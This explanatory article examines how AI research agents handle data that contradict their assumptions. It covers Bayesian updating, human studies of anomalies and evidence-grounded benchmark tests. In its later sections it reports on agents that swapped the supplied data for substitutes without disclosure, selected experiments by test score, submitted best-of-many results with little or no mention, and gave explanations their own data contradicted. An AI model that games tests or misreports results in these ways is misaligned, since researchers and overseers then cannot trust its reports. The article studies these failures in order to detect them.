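# Testing whether AI systems notice when data contradict their working assumptions

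## What does it mean to notice that data contradict an assumption?

Companies and laboratories now give AI systems whole pieces of research, in which the system loads a dataset, analyses it, perhaps plans the next experiment, and writes up the findings. Any such analysis starts from assumptions the system makes before it looks at the data, such as a familiar physical law, the hypothesis its user favours, or the belief that the data file is uncorrupted. Sometimes the data contradict one of these assumptions. Researchers have begun to test what AI systems do then, drawing largely on ideas from statistics, the philosophy of science and the psychology of how people handle unwelcome results.

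Most of these systems are language models, programs that learn to predict what comes next from very large amounts of text and can therefore answer questions and write code. A model's prior knowledge is what it learned in training, before seeing the data it is given. A model alone only produces output such as text. To do research, it needs a scaffold, which is software that prompts it, passes on its tool calls (requests to run a script or open a file, for example) and returns the results. A research agent is a language model that uses a scaffold to carry out an investigation in steps. A trace is the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls and observations in one run. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that researchers can compare systems on the same work.

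### One odd reading, six steps

A working assumption is anything a system takes as true while it analyses data. An anomaly is an observation that would be improbable if that assumption were true. Suppose an agent expects a quantity to be 10.0, with a standard deviation (the typical scatter of readings) of 0.2, and the instrument returns 11.0. That reading is five standard deviations above the expected value. If the scatter follows a bell curve, chance alone produces a deviation at least this large, in either direction, about once in 1.7 million readings.

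Whether a reading of 11.0 is surprising depends on what the agent assumed. If it had assumed a standard deviation of 1.0, about a third of all readings would fall at least as far from the mean, and there would be nothing to notice. Psychologists often define anomalies more loosely. Trickett, Trafton and Schunn (2009), in *How Do Scientists Respond to Anomalies?*, include anything that people generally consider odd or peculiar. Chinn and Brewer (1993), in *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition*, also count data that a theory merely fails to explain. The probabilistic definition is narrower, but it lets a tester work out beforehand what should count as a surprise, provided the assumption is precise enough to yield probabilities. An assumption such as "the data file is sound" is usually too vague for that.

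Once the instrument has produced its 11.0, six separate things have to happen, and each can fail.

1. The result reaches the system. If the agent's script averages the 11.0 with forty-nine readings of 10.0 and prints only the mean, the model receives 10.02 and never has the anomaly in front of it.
2. The system registers the result. The 11.0 may sit in the text that the model receives while nothing the model later writes or does depends on it.
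3. The system reports it. An agent might repeat the measurement three times because of the 11.0 and then leave the whole episode out of its write-up.
4. The system explains it, as a loose cable, say, or a real effect. It may offer no explanation, or one that it never checks.
5. The belief changes. An agent can print the 11.0 in a table and conclude two lines further down, as confidently as before, that the quantity is 10.0.
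6. The next action changes. An agent can write that the instrument needs recalibrating and go on taking readings with it.

For the purposes of a test, noticing means registering an anomaly in a way that shows in the system's words or actions. This definition concerns behaviour and implies nothing about experience. If a model registers the 11.0 internally but shows no sign of it in its words or actions, a tester who has only the trace cannot tell that model from one that missed the value.

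The steps can happen in a different order (a careful agent may well repeat the measurement before explaining anything), and an agent can succeed at one step and fail at the next. Someone who reads only the final write-up would conclude that the agent in the third case missed the anomaly, though the trace shows three repeat measurements. The opposite mistake is to credit an agent for mentioning an anomaly that had no effect on its work, and researchers have found agents that notice without acting. A single yes-or-no score for noticing therefore mixes up failures that need quite different repairs, since a better script would fix the first failure but not the fifth.

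### How far a belief should move

Registering an anomaly does not settle how much to change one's mind. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives it in terms of odds, the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability that it is false. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the hypothesis predicts the evidence than its negation does. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. For an assumption A and evidence e:

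log₂ [P(A | e) / P(not-A | e)] = log₂ [P(A) / P(not-A)] + log₂ [P(e | A) / P(e | not-A)]

Here P(A | e) means the probability of A given e. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and one bit is a factor of two in the odds. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explainer, recommends this form because it separates the strength of the evidence from that of the prior belief. One bit of evidence shifts a belief by one bit, however confident the reasoner was at the start.

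Applying the rule to the reading of 11.0 requires a view of what readings to expect if the assumption is false, which the definition of an anomaly did not include. Suppose the quantity would then be equally likely to lie anywhere between 5 and 15. The probability density at 11.0 is about 0.1 under that alternative and about 0.0000074 under the assumption of 10.0, so the reading favours the alternative by roughly 13,500 to 1, or 13.7 bits.

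An agent that began with odds of 1,000 to 1 on the assumption (just under 10 bits) should end nearly 4 bits against it, with a probability of about 7% that the quantity is 10.0. An agent that began at a million to one should still favour the assumption afterwards, by about 74 to 1. The second agent is right to keep its conclusion, but it would be wrong to keep its old confidence or leave out the reading. Arbital points out the degenerate case of a reasoner that gives a claim a probability of exactly 0 or 1, which no evidence can change.

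In practice, testers have to estimate both an agent's prior odds and the probability of the data under the alternative (a wider range than 5 to 15 would have weakened the evidence). Bayes' rule therefore gives a clear direction for the change but only a rough estimate of its size.

### Which assumption is at fault

The calculation so far assumed that the instrument was reliable. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher who worked around the turn of the twentieth century, argued that logic alone can never justify this assumption. A prediction in physics follows from the hypothesis under test together with a whole body of other theory, including the theory of the instruments. Duhem writes in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that when the prediction fails, the physicist learns that something in the group is mistaken, but not which part.

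His main example comes from optics. F. E. Neumann had assumed that the vibration in polarised light runs parallel to a certain plane. Otto Wiener deduced that a particular arrangement of light beams should then produce dark and light bands. He ran the experiment, saw no such bands, and declared Neumann wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the brightness of light corresponds to the mean kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that if brightness is measured by mean potential energy instead, Neumann's hypothesis is consistent with Wiener's result.

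The same thing happens to the reading of 11.0 once the agent allows for faulty instruments. Suppose one instrument in a hundred is faulty, a faulty one may return anything between 5 and 15, and the prior odds on the value 10.0 are still 1,000 to 1. Bayes' rule then gives the following probabilities, ignoring the remote chance that the value and the first instrument are both wrong. The last column assumes a second instrument with the same scatter and an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of a fault.

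| Explanation | Before any reading | After the first 11.0 | After a second instrument also gives 11.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value is 10.0 and the first instrument is sound | 98.9% | 0.7% | below 0.01% |
| The value is 10.0 and the first instrument is faulty | 1.0% | 90% | 0.7% |
| The value is not 10.0 and the first instrument is sound | 0.1% | 9% | 99% |

After the first reading, the agent should be almost sure that something is wrong but still give the value 10.0 a probability of about 91%. When the instrument was assumed to be reliable, the same reading lowered that probability to 7%. The reading is equally likely whether the instrument is bad or the value is wrong, so it doesn't change the odds between them. A measurement with different equipment can tell them apart, so what the agent does next, in the sixth step, often matters more than the explanation it gives in the fourth.

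Scientists have no fixed rule for deciding which assumption to give up when data contradict a prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes two cases from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the mechanics and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also differed from the prediction, it was just as reasonable to keep the mechanics, and astronomers postulated a planet called Vulcan. But Vulcan didn't exist, and Einstein's general relativity later explained the orbit.

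When data contradict a hypothesis, either the hypothesis or the instrument may be wrong, which makes it hard to score an AI system's response. If an agent can pass only by abandoning the hypothesis, one that sensibly suspects the instrument will fail, but if any complaint about the instrument is enough, an agent that always blames the instrument will pass.

### How people respond

Chinn and Brewer, who worked on science teaching, searched education research and the history of science for cases in which people met data that their theory could not explain. They sorted the responses into seven kinds by whether the person accepts the data, explains them, and changes the theory. The last column below applies their scheme to the reading of 11.0.

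| Response | Accepts the data? | Explains them? | Changes the theory? | Faced with 11.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | no | no | no | carries on without comment |
| Rejecting | no | yes | no | "The sensor was loose" |
| Excluding | yes or maybe | no | no | "My theory does not cover that" |
| Holding in abeyance | yes | not yet | no | "The theory will explain it one day" |
| Reinterpreting | yes | yes | no | "That is 10.0 plus a background signal" |
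| Peripheral change | yes | yes | partly | "It is 10.0, except in hot weather" |
| Theory change | yes | yes | yes | "The value is not 10.0" |

Six of the seven responses leave the core of the theory unchanged. In a chemistry course that Chinn and Brewer cite, undergraduates obtained correct results that contradicted their beliefs, and 45% of them said the results were mistaken. Nearly half of those students gave only a vague reason or none. In one of Chinn and Brewer's own studies, a student read evidence designed to count against the theory that a meteor caused a mass extinction. He wrote that the evidence further proved the theory, and he rated his belief in it higher than before.

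The six theory-preserving responses are not necessarily errors. Theory change is the desired result in a classroom because the teacher already knows which theory is right, but in research nobody knows. Chinn and Brewer quote the physicist Richard Muller, who estimated that a scientist who dismisses every claim of a great discovery out of hand will be right 95% of the time. The catalogue also rests on selected examples, so it shows that these responses occur but not how often. Its first category also combines two of the six steps. For example, a pupil named Maria read a passage on how all food traces back to green plants and said afterwards that it was about getting milk from cows. Chinn and Brewer could not tell whether she had skipped the new information or read it very superficially.

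In *Puzzles and Peculiarities*, Trickett, Schunn and Trafton filmed two astronomers discussing new observations of a ring galaxy for 53 minutes, and a physicist thinking aloud for 15 minutes about the output of his own computer model of a laser striking a pellet. They marked every first mention of a feature in the data as a "noticing". Two coders independently judged whether each feature was anomalous or expected, based on the scientists' explicit remarks ("That's odd"), their questions about the feature, knowledge of the field, or a comparison with a feature already classified.

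Of the 27 features the astronomers noticed, the coders classed 33% as anomalous and 48% as expected, and disagreed on the rest. The physicist noticed nine, four of each kind and one in dispute. That is one anomaly every six minutes for the astronomers and every four for the physicist. The scientists also returned to anomalies more often than to expected features. While the same image was on the screen, the astronomers came back to each anomaly 7.4 times on average and to each expected feature 1.7 times; the physicist averaged 5.0 and 1.2. *That's Odd! How Scientists Respond to Anomalous Data*, an earlier paper by Trickett, Trafton and colleagues on the same sessions, divided the recordings by topic instead of by image and found a smaller gap in the same direction for the physicist, 3.0 against 1.25.

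The scientists proposed an explanation within ten utterances for most anomalies, but rarely for expected features. One anomaly was a large mass of gas in which no stars seemed to be forming. The astronomers tried several explanations and agreed to "gloss over it", but they kept returning to it for about 20 minutes and proposed four more explanations. The physicist didn't see a peak he was sure should be there, and rescaled the display until it appeared.

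Trickett and colleagues contrast these results with earlier experiments, beginning with Peter Wason's 1960 rule-discovery task, that suggested people seek confirming evidence and neglect the rest. They point out that those tasks were abstract, whereas the scientists they studied knew the field and had a stake in the data. Their results conflict less with Chinn and Brewer's catalogue than they seem to, because the two works concentrate on different steps. The films show experts registering anomalies, trying to explain them and changing what they looked at next, but nobody is shown giving up a theory, and several of the puzzles were still unresolved when the sessions ended.

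People's goals also seem to affect how they respond to an anomaly. Trickett and colleagues (2009) compared experts in basic science with navy weather forecasters. The basic scientists tended to resolve an anomaly by running a mental "what if" simulation, while the forecasters mentally adjusted the picture in front of them. A forecaster has to deliver a forecast and has no reason to question the physics of the atmosphere, so may treat an anomaly as little more than a nuisance.

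Three people in two sessions are weak evidence about scientists in general. A more basic limit is that the filming method records only the anomalies that somebody remarked on. Nobody knows how many others were on the screen, so the study cannot measure what share the scientists missed.

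## Why do missed contradictions lead to confident but unsound conclusions?

A system that overlooks one anomaly in a long investigation may do little harm, since later results can make up for it. But if it overlooks contradicting results more often than confirming ones, the evidence it works from is biased, and collecting more data can make its conclusion worse.

### An illustration with invented numbers

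Suppose a system tests a false hypothesis many times. The tests are noisy, so each one confirms the hypothesis with probability 0.4 and contradicts it with probability 0.6. If the hypothesis were true, these probabilities would be reversed. By Bayes' rule, a confirming result multiplies the odds on the hypothesis by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and a contradicting result divides them by 1.5.

In 100 tests, a system that registers every result will typically see 40 confirmations and 60 contradictions. The 20 extra contradictions move it in the right direction, from even odds to about 3,300 to 1 against the hypothesis.

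Now suppose the system registers every confirmation but only a fraction q of the contradictions, and carries on as if the other tests had never happened. Its log odds on the false hypothesis then change, on average, by this much per test:

(0.4 − 0.6q) × log₂ 1.5 bits

This is positive whenever q is below 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. With q = 0.5, the system registers about 40 confirmations and 30 contradictions in 100 tests. The surplus of ten confirmations gives odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the system is 98% confident in a false assumption. The table shows the confidence the average drift produces, starting from 50%.

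| Share of contradictions registered | After 10 tests | After 100 tests | After 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31% | 0.03% | practically 0% |
| 80% | 42% | 4% | practically 0% |
| Two-thirds | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Half | 60% | 98% | practically 100% |
| A quarter | 73% | above 99.9% | practically 100% |

With q = 0.5, the system still leans against the hypothesis after 100 tests in about one run in ten, because those runs happened to include unusually many contradictions. After 1,000 tests, it does so in fewer than one run in 10,000. More data therefore make the system more confident and less likely to avoid the error by chance.

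The two-thirds threshold depends on how noisy the tests are. If a false hypothesis passed each test with probability 0.1 instead of 0.4, a system could miss almost eight contradictions in nine and still move towards the truth. If it passed with probability 0.45, the system would have to notice more than 82% of contradictions to do the same. Missing contradictions is therefore most dangerous when a conclusion rests on many results that are each weak evidence.

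The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Repeated analyses of one dataset are not independent, and a system that treats them as if they were will be overconfident in whichever conclusion it reaches. The calculation also assumes that the system misses only contradictions. A system that missed confirmations just as often would still move toward the correct conclusion, but more slowly.

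Treating missed results as absent is also an assumption, and without it the error could be larger or smaller. Chinn and Brewer's student made a worse mistake than overlooking contrary evidence when he read it as further proof of his theory. If a system counted each missed contradiction as a confirmation, the threshold would rise to five-sixths, and q = 0.5 would lead to odds of about 11 million to 1 after 100 tests. But a system that kept a list of its tests would find 30 without results. If it knew that only contradictions go missing, it could count all 30 as contradictions and recover the right answer.

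The value of q for a real agent is hard to establish. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents left evidence unused in 68% of the traces analysed. That figure can't be used as q because it counts traces rather than individual contradicting results.

### Claims that an agent's own data contradicted

Individual cases are easier to document. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, 2026) gave research agents a particle physics problem. A muon or an electron passes a light detector buried in ice, and the agents must find out whether the light's arrival times reveal which particle it was. The agents could simulate both particles at distances of 10 to 25 metres.

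One way to tell the two particles apart is the early fraction, the share of an event's photons that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first. It is higher for muons, although at 25 metres there is too little light to show this reliably in one run. The spread of the arrival times is nearly the same for both particles at 10 metres and separates them only at greater distances.

Eulig ran Claude Opus 4.6 twenty times, under four sets of instructions, and two Gemini 2.5 models eight times in total. In four of the Claude runs and three of the Gemini runs, the agent presented data that supported its result, but defended the result with an explanation that its data contradicted or that went beyond what it had tested.

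In one of the Claude runs, the instructions falsely stated that electrons have the higher early fraction. The agent checked this claim and rejected it, as happened in all five Claude runs with those instructions. It then recommended using the spread instead, because it believed that geometry gives muon light a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds. In its own table, the spread at 10 metres was 6.73 nanoseconds for muons and 6.52 for electrons. The agent also dismissed the early fraction, saying that the direction of the difference was unreliable, although muons had the higher early fraction at all three distances in its table. It had rejected a false belief from its instructions but later failed to check one it had produced itself.

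A Gemini run got further through the six steps. The agent reported that muons had the larger spread closer in, but that electrons had the larger spread at 25 metres. It attributed the reversal to scattered light without testing that explanation, and still called the spread a robust indicator. When Eulig pooled many runs, muons had the larger spread at 25 metres too, so the reversal was probably chance and the agent was right not to abandon its finding that muons generally have the larger spread. But it was wrong to call the measure robust, because the order of the two particles reversed in 10 of 25 single runs at 10 metres.

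Three other Claude runs failed at the first step because the agents never calculated the number that would have contradicted their conclusion. They calculated the fraction of light that fell in the first 20–25% of each event's duration. At 10 metres this was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, and all three agents concluded that electron light has a sharper front. But an electron event contains about eight times as many photons, so a few late ones stretch its duration and most of the light then falls in the first quarter. Counting the photons in the first nanosecond, from the same files, gives 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons.

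Eulig claims only that such failures exist. He used one simulation and classified the runs himself after they had finished, so the seven cases in 28 runs are not a reliable estimate of how often the failures occur.

### How the error stays hidden

Someone who reads only an agent's write-up sees the conclusion and the results that support it. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how much harder this makes it to detect faults. For each of four methodological faults, they assembled 200 AI-generated projects, half with the fault and half without, and had a language model classify them. Given only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time, though it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. The researchers planted some of the faults by hand, and none of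 the four was an overlooked anomaly, but overlooked anomalies present the same difficulty because the evidence lies outside the paper.

An unsound conclusion can still pass a review or a benchmark. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which human reviewers found fabricated or unsupported claims in manuscripts that automated review had accepted. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reports that agents can keep most of their benchmark credit after testers remove the evidence behind the answer.

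Running the agent again guards against missed contradictions only if the runs fail independently. If five runs each had an independent 50% chance of missing a contradiction, all five would miss it about 3% of the time. If the runs always failed together, all five would miss it 50% of the time, and their agreement would look like strong support for the wrong conclusion. In Eulig's experiment, three of the five runs that started from an open question made the same mistake about the early light, although they had no contact with one another.

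Using models from different companies may help less than one would hope. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, gave 12 models from four providers about a hundred papers in materials science and biology, and asked for new hypotheses extending each one. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. For the materials papers, answers from different providers averaged 0.64, and repeated answers from a single model averaged 0.72. Ten hypotheses from one model amounted to 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten models to only 3.6. This evidence is limited because all the models had read the same paper, which would make anyone's suggestions more alike, and because models that propose similar ideas don't necessarily overlook the same anomalies.

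Once someone publishes the conclusion, other people start from it. Suppose a second system takes every result into account but uses the first system's odds of 58 to 1 as its prior. It would need about 50 tests, on average, to get back to even odds. Luo and colleagues warn that leaving out negative findings misleads later work, though they did not measure the effect.

Bisht and colleagues describe a slower version of the same process. Journals publish few failed experiments, so language models trained on published work get few examples of researchers giving up a hypothesis. As evidence that the missing failures matter, they cite a 2016 chemistry study by Raccuglia and colleagues, in which a machine-learning model trained on unpublished failed syntheses chose reaction conditions better than experienced chemists did.

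### Overlooked, withheld and invented results

A write-up can also omit a contradiction that the system noticed, or include results that no experiment produced. One agent might overlook the reading of 11.0 from the previous section. Another might notice it but report only the readings near 10.0, which is selective reporting. A third might report a reading of 10.0 that no instrument returned, which is fabrication. The three papers could be identical, so a reader would need each agent's trace to know which of these happened.

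Luo and colleagues, in Nihar Shah's group at Carnegie Mellon University, looked for several kinds of misconduct in Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper. They invented a task that no model could have been trained on. The system has to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting rows of coloured shapes. The researchers then secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A sound method could score only about 80% or 70% on such data, and they gave that figure in the instructions as the best known result.

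AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97% in another. In these runs it had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it generated itself, and had not looked at the test data. The papers sometimes did not mention the replacement. Agent Laboratory also replaced the supplied data in two of its 20 runs, and neither paper disclosed it. In one of those runs, the log records faster training as the reason.

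A perfect score on a task where the best known result is 80% is also an anomaly, and a careful researcher would look for a mistake before reporting it. The same run can therefore involve both undisclosed data and a missed warning sign.

The group found that both systems report selectively when they choose which experiment to develop or write up. The step that scores candidate experiments has access to their results on the test data, which should play no part in the choice. The researchers took sets of five candidates and reversed only their test results, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results now had the best test result. AI Scientist v2 never picked that candidate before the change, but picked it in 49% of trials afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%. This bias is part of the systems' design, so it would occur even if the model that writes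 the paper accurately described everything it received.

Shah has described the findings in stronger terms than the paper does. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, citing a report in *Science*, he told a conference in Vancouver that the agents fabricated results when experiments did not go as expected. The paper documents undisclosed synthetic data and selection by test score, but reports no evidence that either system deliberately misused metrics. Jeff Clune, one of the developers of AI Scientist v2, responded that his team does not advocate publishing such output as it stands.

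In some later cases, the reporting is clearly selective. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a case study in which agents trained many near-identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. The agents described the practice in their transcripts, so in at least that sense they knew what they were doing.

Misreporting also seems to be common in newer systems. In *RIDAR*, Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026) ran six combinations of model and scaffold, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, on 50 research tasks. Their automated detector flagged at least one violation of research integrity in 299 of the 300 runs. Misreported work and inflated contributions made up 57.6% of the flagged violations. In a separate comparison, about 87% of the detector's findings matched violations marked by human experts. However, a count of misreported results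 does not distinguish those the agent overlooked from those it noticed but left out.

Requiring agents to report every run would address much selective reporting, but an agent cannot report a contradiction it never noticed.

### Does it matter how a system reached its result?

Ríos-García and colleagues hold that whether a result is justified depends on the process that produced it. They argue that if an agent gets the right answer while ignoring contrary evidence, nobody knows how reliable it will be on the next problem. In Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, Kevin Jablonka, a member of the group, says that scientists typically can't trust a result unless they also trust the process that led to it.

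The usual reply is that an independent check can justify a result however it was reached. In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery (how a person comes by an idea) from the context of justification (the grounds for accepting it). Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, applies this distinction to AI. The chemist August Kekulé claimed to have found the structure of benzene in a dream, which is no argument against the structure. Neural networks at DeepMind picked out patterns in the mathematics of knots, and once mathematicians had proved the resulting theorems, it no longer mattered that nobody could follow the networks' reasoning.

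The reply seems right about mathematical proof, because a valid proof is valid however many failed attempts the system ignored. Ríos-García and colleagues therefore claim too much in their most general statements, though their abstract makes the narrower claim that the agents' own process cannot justify the results.

Their position is much stronger for conclusions that rest on a tally of tests. Suppose two systems both report 40 confirmations and 30 contradictions, using the probabilities from the illustration. If the first ran 70 tests, its report favours the hypothesis by 58 to 1. If the second ran 100 and lost 30 contradictions, its full record counts against the hypothesis by 3,300 to 1. The process is part of the evidence in this kind of research because the reports are identical, and a reader can't interpret them without knowing how each system collected and kept its results. Even here,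 a fresh set of tests with every result counted would settle the question without anyone reading a trace.

A check also has to cover the same range of conditions as the claim. Eulig accepts that testing the output is enough when people will use a system under the conditions in which they tested it, but scientific claims usually extend beyond those conditions. For example, the measure that his three Claude runs misread separates the particles well at 10 metres and not at all at 25. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) describes a similar problem in simulated worlds with altered physical laws, where agents often made successful predictions from the wrong mechanism.

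Eulig's remedy is a wider check of the output. It uses the agent's explanation to make a prediction for a distance that the agent did not use as support, then compares the prediction with the simulation. This exposed four of the seven faulty explanations. He found the other three only by recalculating the data with the correct measure, which nobody would have in a new field. He designed both checks after classifying the runs, so they may do worse on new cases, and an explanation that passes could still be wrong.

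The remaining difficulty, central to the argument of Bisht and colleagues, is the time and work needed to check a result. A proof assistant, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, can check a proof within seconds. A quantum-mechanical calculation for a new material takes hours and yields only a proxy for stability. Making the material can take months, and chemists then have to interpret the outcome before it counts as evidence. Bisht and colleagues therefore exclude mathematics from their claim that current agents are not built for autonomous discovery in the natural sciences, though they consider them useful as assistants to human scientists. In their main example, the search for solid battery electrolytes, an unexpected conductivity reading should cast doubt on the assumed way that ions move through the material, but they say current systems discard it as noise.

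They did not test that claim on an electrolyte. They rely on Ríos-García and colleagues for the general pattern, but that work adds little independent support because Jablonka and N. M. Anoop Krishnan co-wrote both.

In response to the objection that human scientists are biased too, Bisht and colleagues argue that science corrects individuals through replication and criticism, and that adding more AI systems that think alike would supply little of either. This argument relies heavily on their finding about similar hypotheses, which is not a measure of shared errors. It also does not rule out correction by human critics or by a laboratory with different equipment.

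AI systems may produce more results than anyone can check. Bisht and colleagues note that GNoME, an AI system for finding new materials, predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, of which independent experiments had produced 736 when the predictions were published. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes a similar problem in mathematics, where mathematicians were still working through a 166-page claimed result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, when hundreds more AI-generated manuscripts appeared.

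A record of the process helps people decide which results to trust when most will go unchecked for a long time. Mo argues that fields without proofs need such records by default. Bisht and colleagues propose that AI systems register each hypothesis in a public database before testing it. Readers could then see which hypotheses never led to a reported result. Similarly, the system in the illustration could find its missing contradictions by counting its tests.

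## How can a test tell whether a conclusion follows the data?

People who ask whether a conclusion follows the evidence want to know whether the agent would have concluded something else from different data. To find out, a tester has to change the data and run the agent again, because a full record shows only what the agent did with the data it had.

### Why one run is not enough

Many benchmarks give an agent a question and a dataset, then compare its final answer with an answer key. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Kate Zhang and Yuante Li point out that this assumes the agent got its answer from the dataset. One question they examine asks which of four genes identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The data file records how active each gene is in each cell. The answer in the key is PECAM1, which many biologists could name without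 opening the file.

Suppose two agents take this question. The first calculates how much more active each of the four genes is in endothelial cells than in other cells, and picks the gene with the largest difference. The second learned in training that PECAM1 marks endothelial cells and gives that answer whatever the file contains. A single run cannot separate them, for these reasons:

1. On the original file, both agents answer PECAM1.
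2. The score depends only on the answer, so both get full marks.
3. Repeating the run changes nothing, because each agent gives the same answer every time.
4. Reading the traces may not help. The second agent might carry out the whole analysis before answering from memory, and on this file the analysis agrees with its memory.
5. If the tester exchanges the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 (a gene typical of muscle stem cells) in every cell, the first agent answers PAX7 and the second still answers PECAM1.

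The agents differ only in how they would respond to other data, so the tester has to give them other data. Real agents can also reach the correct answer by elimination, ruling out three options without ever measuring the fourth.

### Taking the data away

The simplest change is to remove the data and see whether the system can still answer. Researchers have done this with natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether a first sentence implies a second, contradicts it or leaves it open. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) reports that a simple text classifier could do well from the second sentence alone, because the people who wrote the sentences had habits. To write an implied sentence, for instance, they often took the first sentence and removed the gender or the number. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) describes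 the same kind of check and argues that interesting inferences should depend on both sentences.

These checks, known as partial-input baselines, can mislead in two ways. A system that fails when part of the input is removed may still be using a shortcut that needs only a little of that part. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), a classifier that saw only the second sentence was right 70% of the time, and adding one word from the first raised this to 75%. A system that can answer without the context may also still use it, as *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) claims.

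Both problems also affect research agents. According to *HeurekaBench* (2026), GPT-5 answered 53% of the questions in BAISBench, a biology benchmark, without seeing the accompanying data. Memory could therefore account for that share of an agent's answers, but an agent given the data may reach its answers differently.

Comparing total scores with and without data doesn't show whether a conclusion follows the data either. In *NIBench* (2026), a brain imaging benchmark, access to the data raised Claude Opus 5.5's score from 59.3% to 73.1% across three research questions. But on one of those questions, the data corrected the model's usual answer on one claim and made it wrong on three.

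Contrast sets are a closer precursor to Zhang and Li's test. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), experts write slightly altered versions of a test example, each with its own right answer, and a model counts as consistent only if it gets every version right. A paired-data test applies this idea to data files.

### Preserving, withdrawing and reversing the evidence

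The questions come from BAISBench, which Luo, Jia and colleagues (2025) describe in *Benchmarking AI scientists for omics data–driven biological discovery*. They built it from 41 published single-cell studies, which measure gene activity separately in thousands of cells. They used GPT-4o to turn the papers' conclusions into 193 multiple-choice questions, and supplied the data behind those conclusions.

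Zhang and Li found 22 questions that a single statistic could settle, and they pre-registered these statistics, meaning they fixed them in advance. For the tendon question, the statistic is the comparison the first agent made above, which is each gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells.

They then dropped four of the 22 questions because the original data did not support the answer key. For example, the data for one question showed a tie, and the files for another didn't contain the relevant gene. An analyst who followed the data faithfully could have lost marks on these questions even with the unedited files.

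For each of the remaining 18 questions, they made three edited versions of the data. The table shows the edits for the tendon question.

| Version | Edit | Answer the data support |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | PECAM1 |
| Preserved | reorder the cells and genes, rename the cell and donor labels | PECAM1 |
| Withdrawn | delete PECAM1 everywhere in the file | none |
| Reversed | exchange the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell | PAX7 |

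The preserved version is a control. It contains the same evidence as the original, so if an agent's answer changes, the cause is chance or the handling of the file.

Other questions needed different edits. Zhang and Li reversed the answer to a question about the most common type of cell by removing cells of that type until another type was more common. They withdrew the evidence for a comparison between patients and healthy people by deleting the healthy people's data. They recalculated the statistic on every file to confirm that each edit had worked.

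An agent could still detect an edit from other information in the files. Files of this kind often hold saved summary statistics for each gene and results of earlier analyses, so an agent might find the old values there even after the main table has changed. Time stamps could also show which files were edited. Zhang and Li therefore passed every version, including the original, through the same program, which removed the saved statistics and results and gave compressed tables a time stamp of zero. Every file kept the benchmark's original name.

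### How evidence-grounded accuracy works

To calculate evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA), the tester matches each run on the original data with a run of the same agent on the withdrawn data and another on the reversed data. In simplified notation:

EGA = (1/N) × Σ (C × W × R)

Here N is the number of matched sets of runs, and the sum goes over all of them. Each of the other letters is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't:

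- C: the answer on the original data matches the key.
- W: when the evidence is missing, the agent changes its answer or reports that the data cannot decide.
- R: on the reversed data, the agent gives the answer that those data support.

The formula multiplies the three, so an agent earns credit only if it meets all of them. For the tendon question, all 16 runs answered PECAM1 on the original data, so accuracy was 100%. Their answers on the other versions were as follows.

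| Agent | Runs | Evidence withdrawn | Evidence reversed | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | PECAM1, but reports missing support | PAX7 | yes |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 2 | PECAM1, "partially supports" | PAX7 | no |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 1 | PECAM1, "partially supports" | PECAM1 | no |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6-Sol | 3 each | PECAM1, "partially supports" | PECAM1 | no |
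| Biomni (running Sonnet 5) | 1 | PECAM1, "partially supports" | PECAM1 | no |

Only three of the 16 runs earn credit, so evidence-grounded accuracy is 19%. Zhang and Li say the eleven runs that never changed their answer from PECAM1 show a pattern of recall, and the two Terra runs that changed it only on reversed data show a pattern of elimination. They caution that these are patterns in the answers, since nobody observed the reasoning.

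In one of the Opus runs, the agent clearly noticed a problem but didn't act on it. It wrote that PECAM1 was not in the dataset's gene list and then chose PECAM1 as "the only option left". In terms of the six steps described earlier, the evidence that the gene was missing reached the agent, which registered and reported it but did not change its conclusion.

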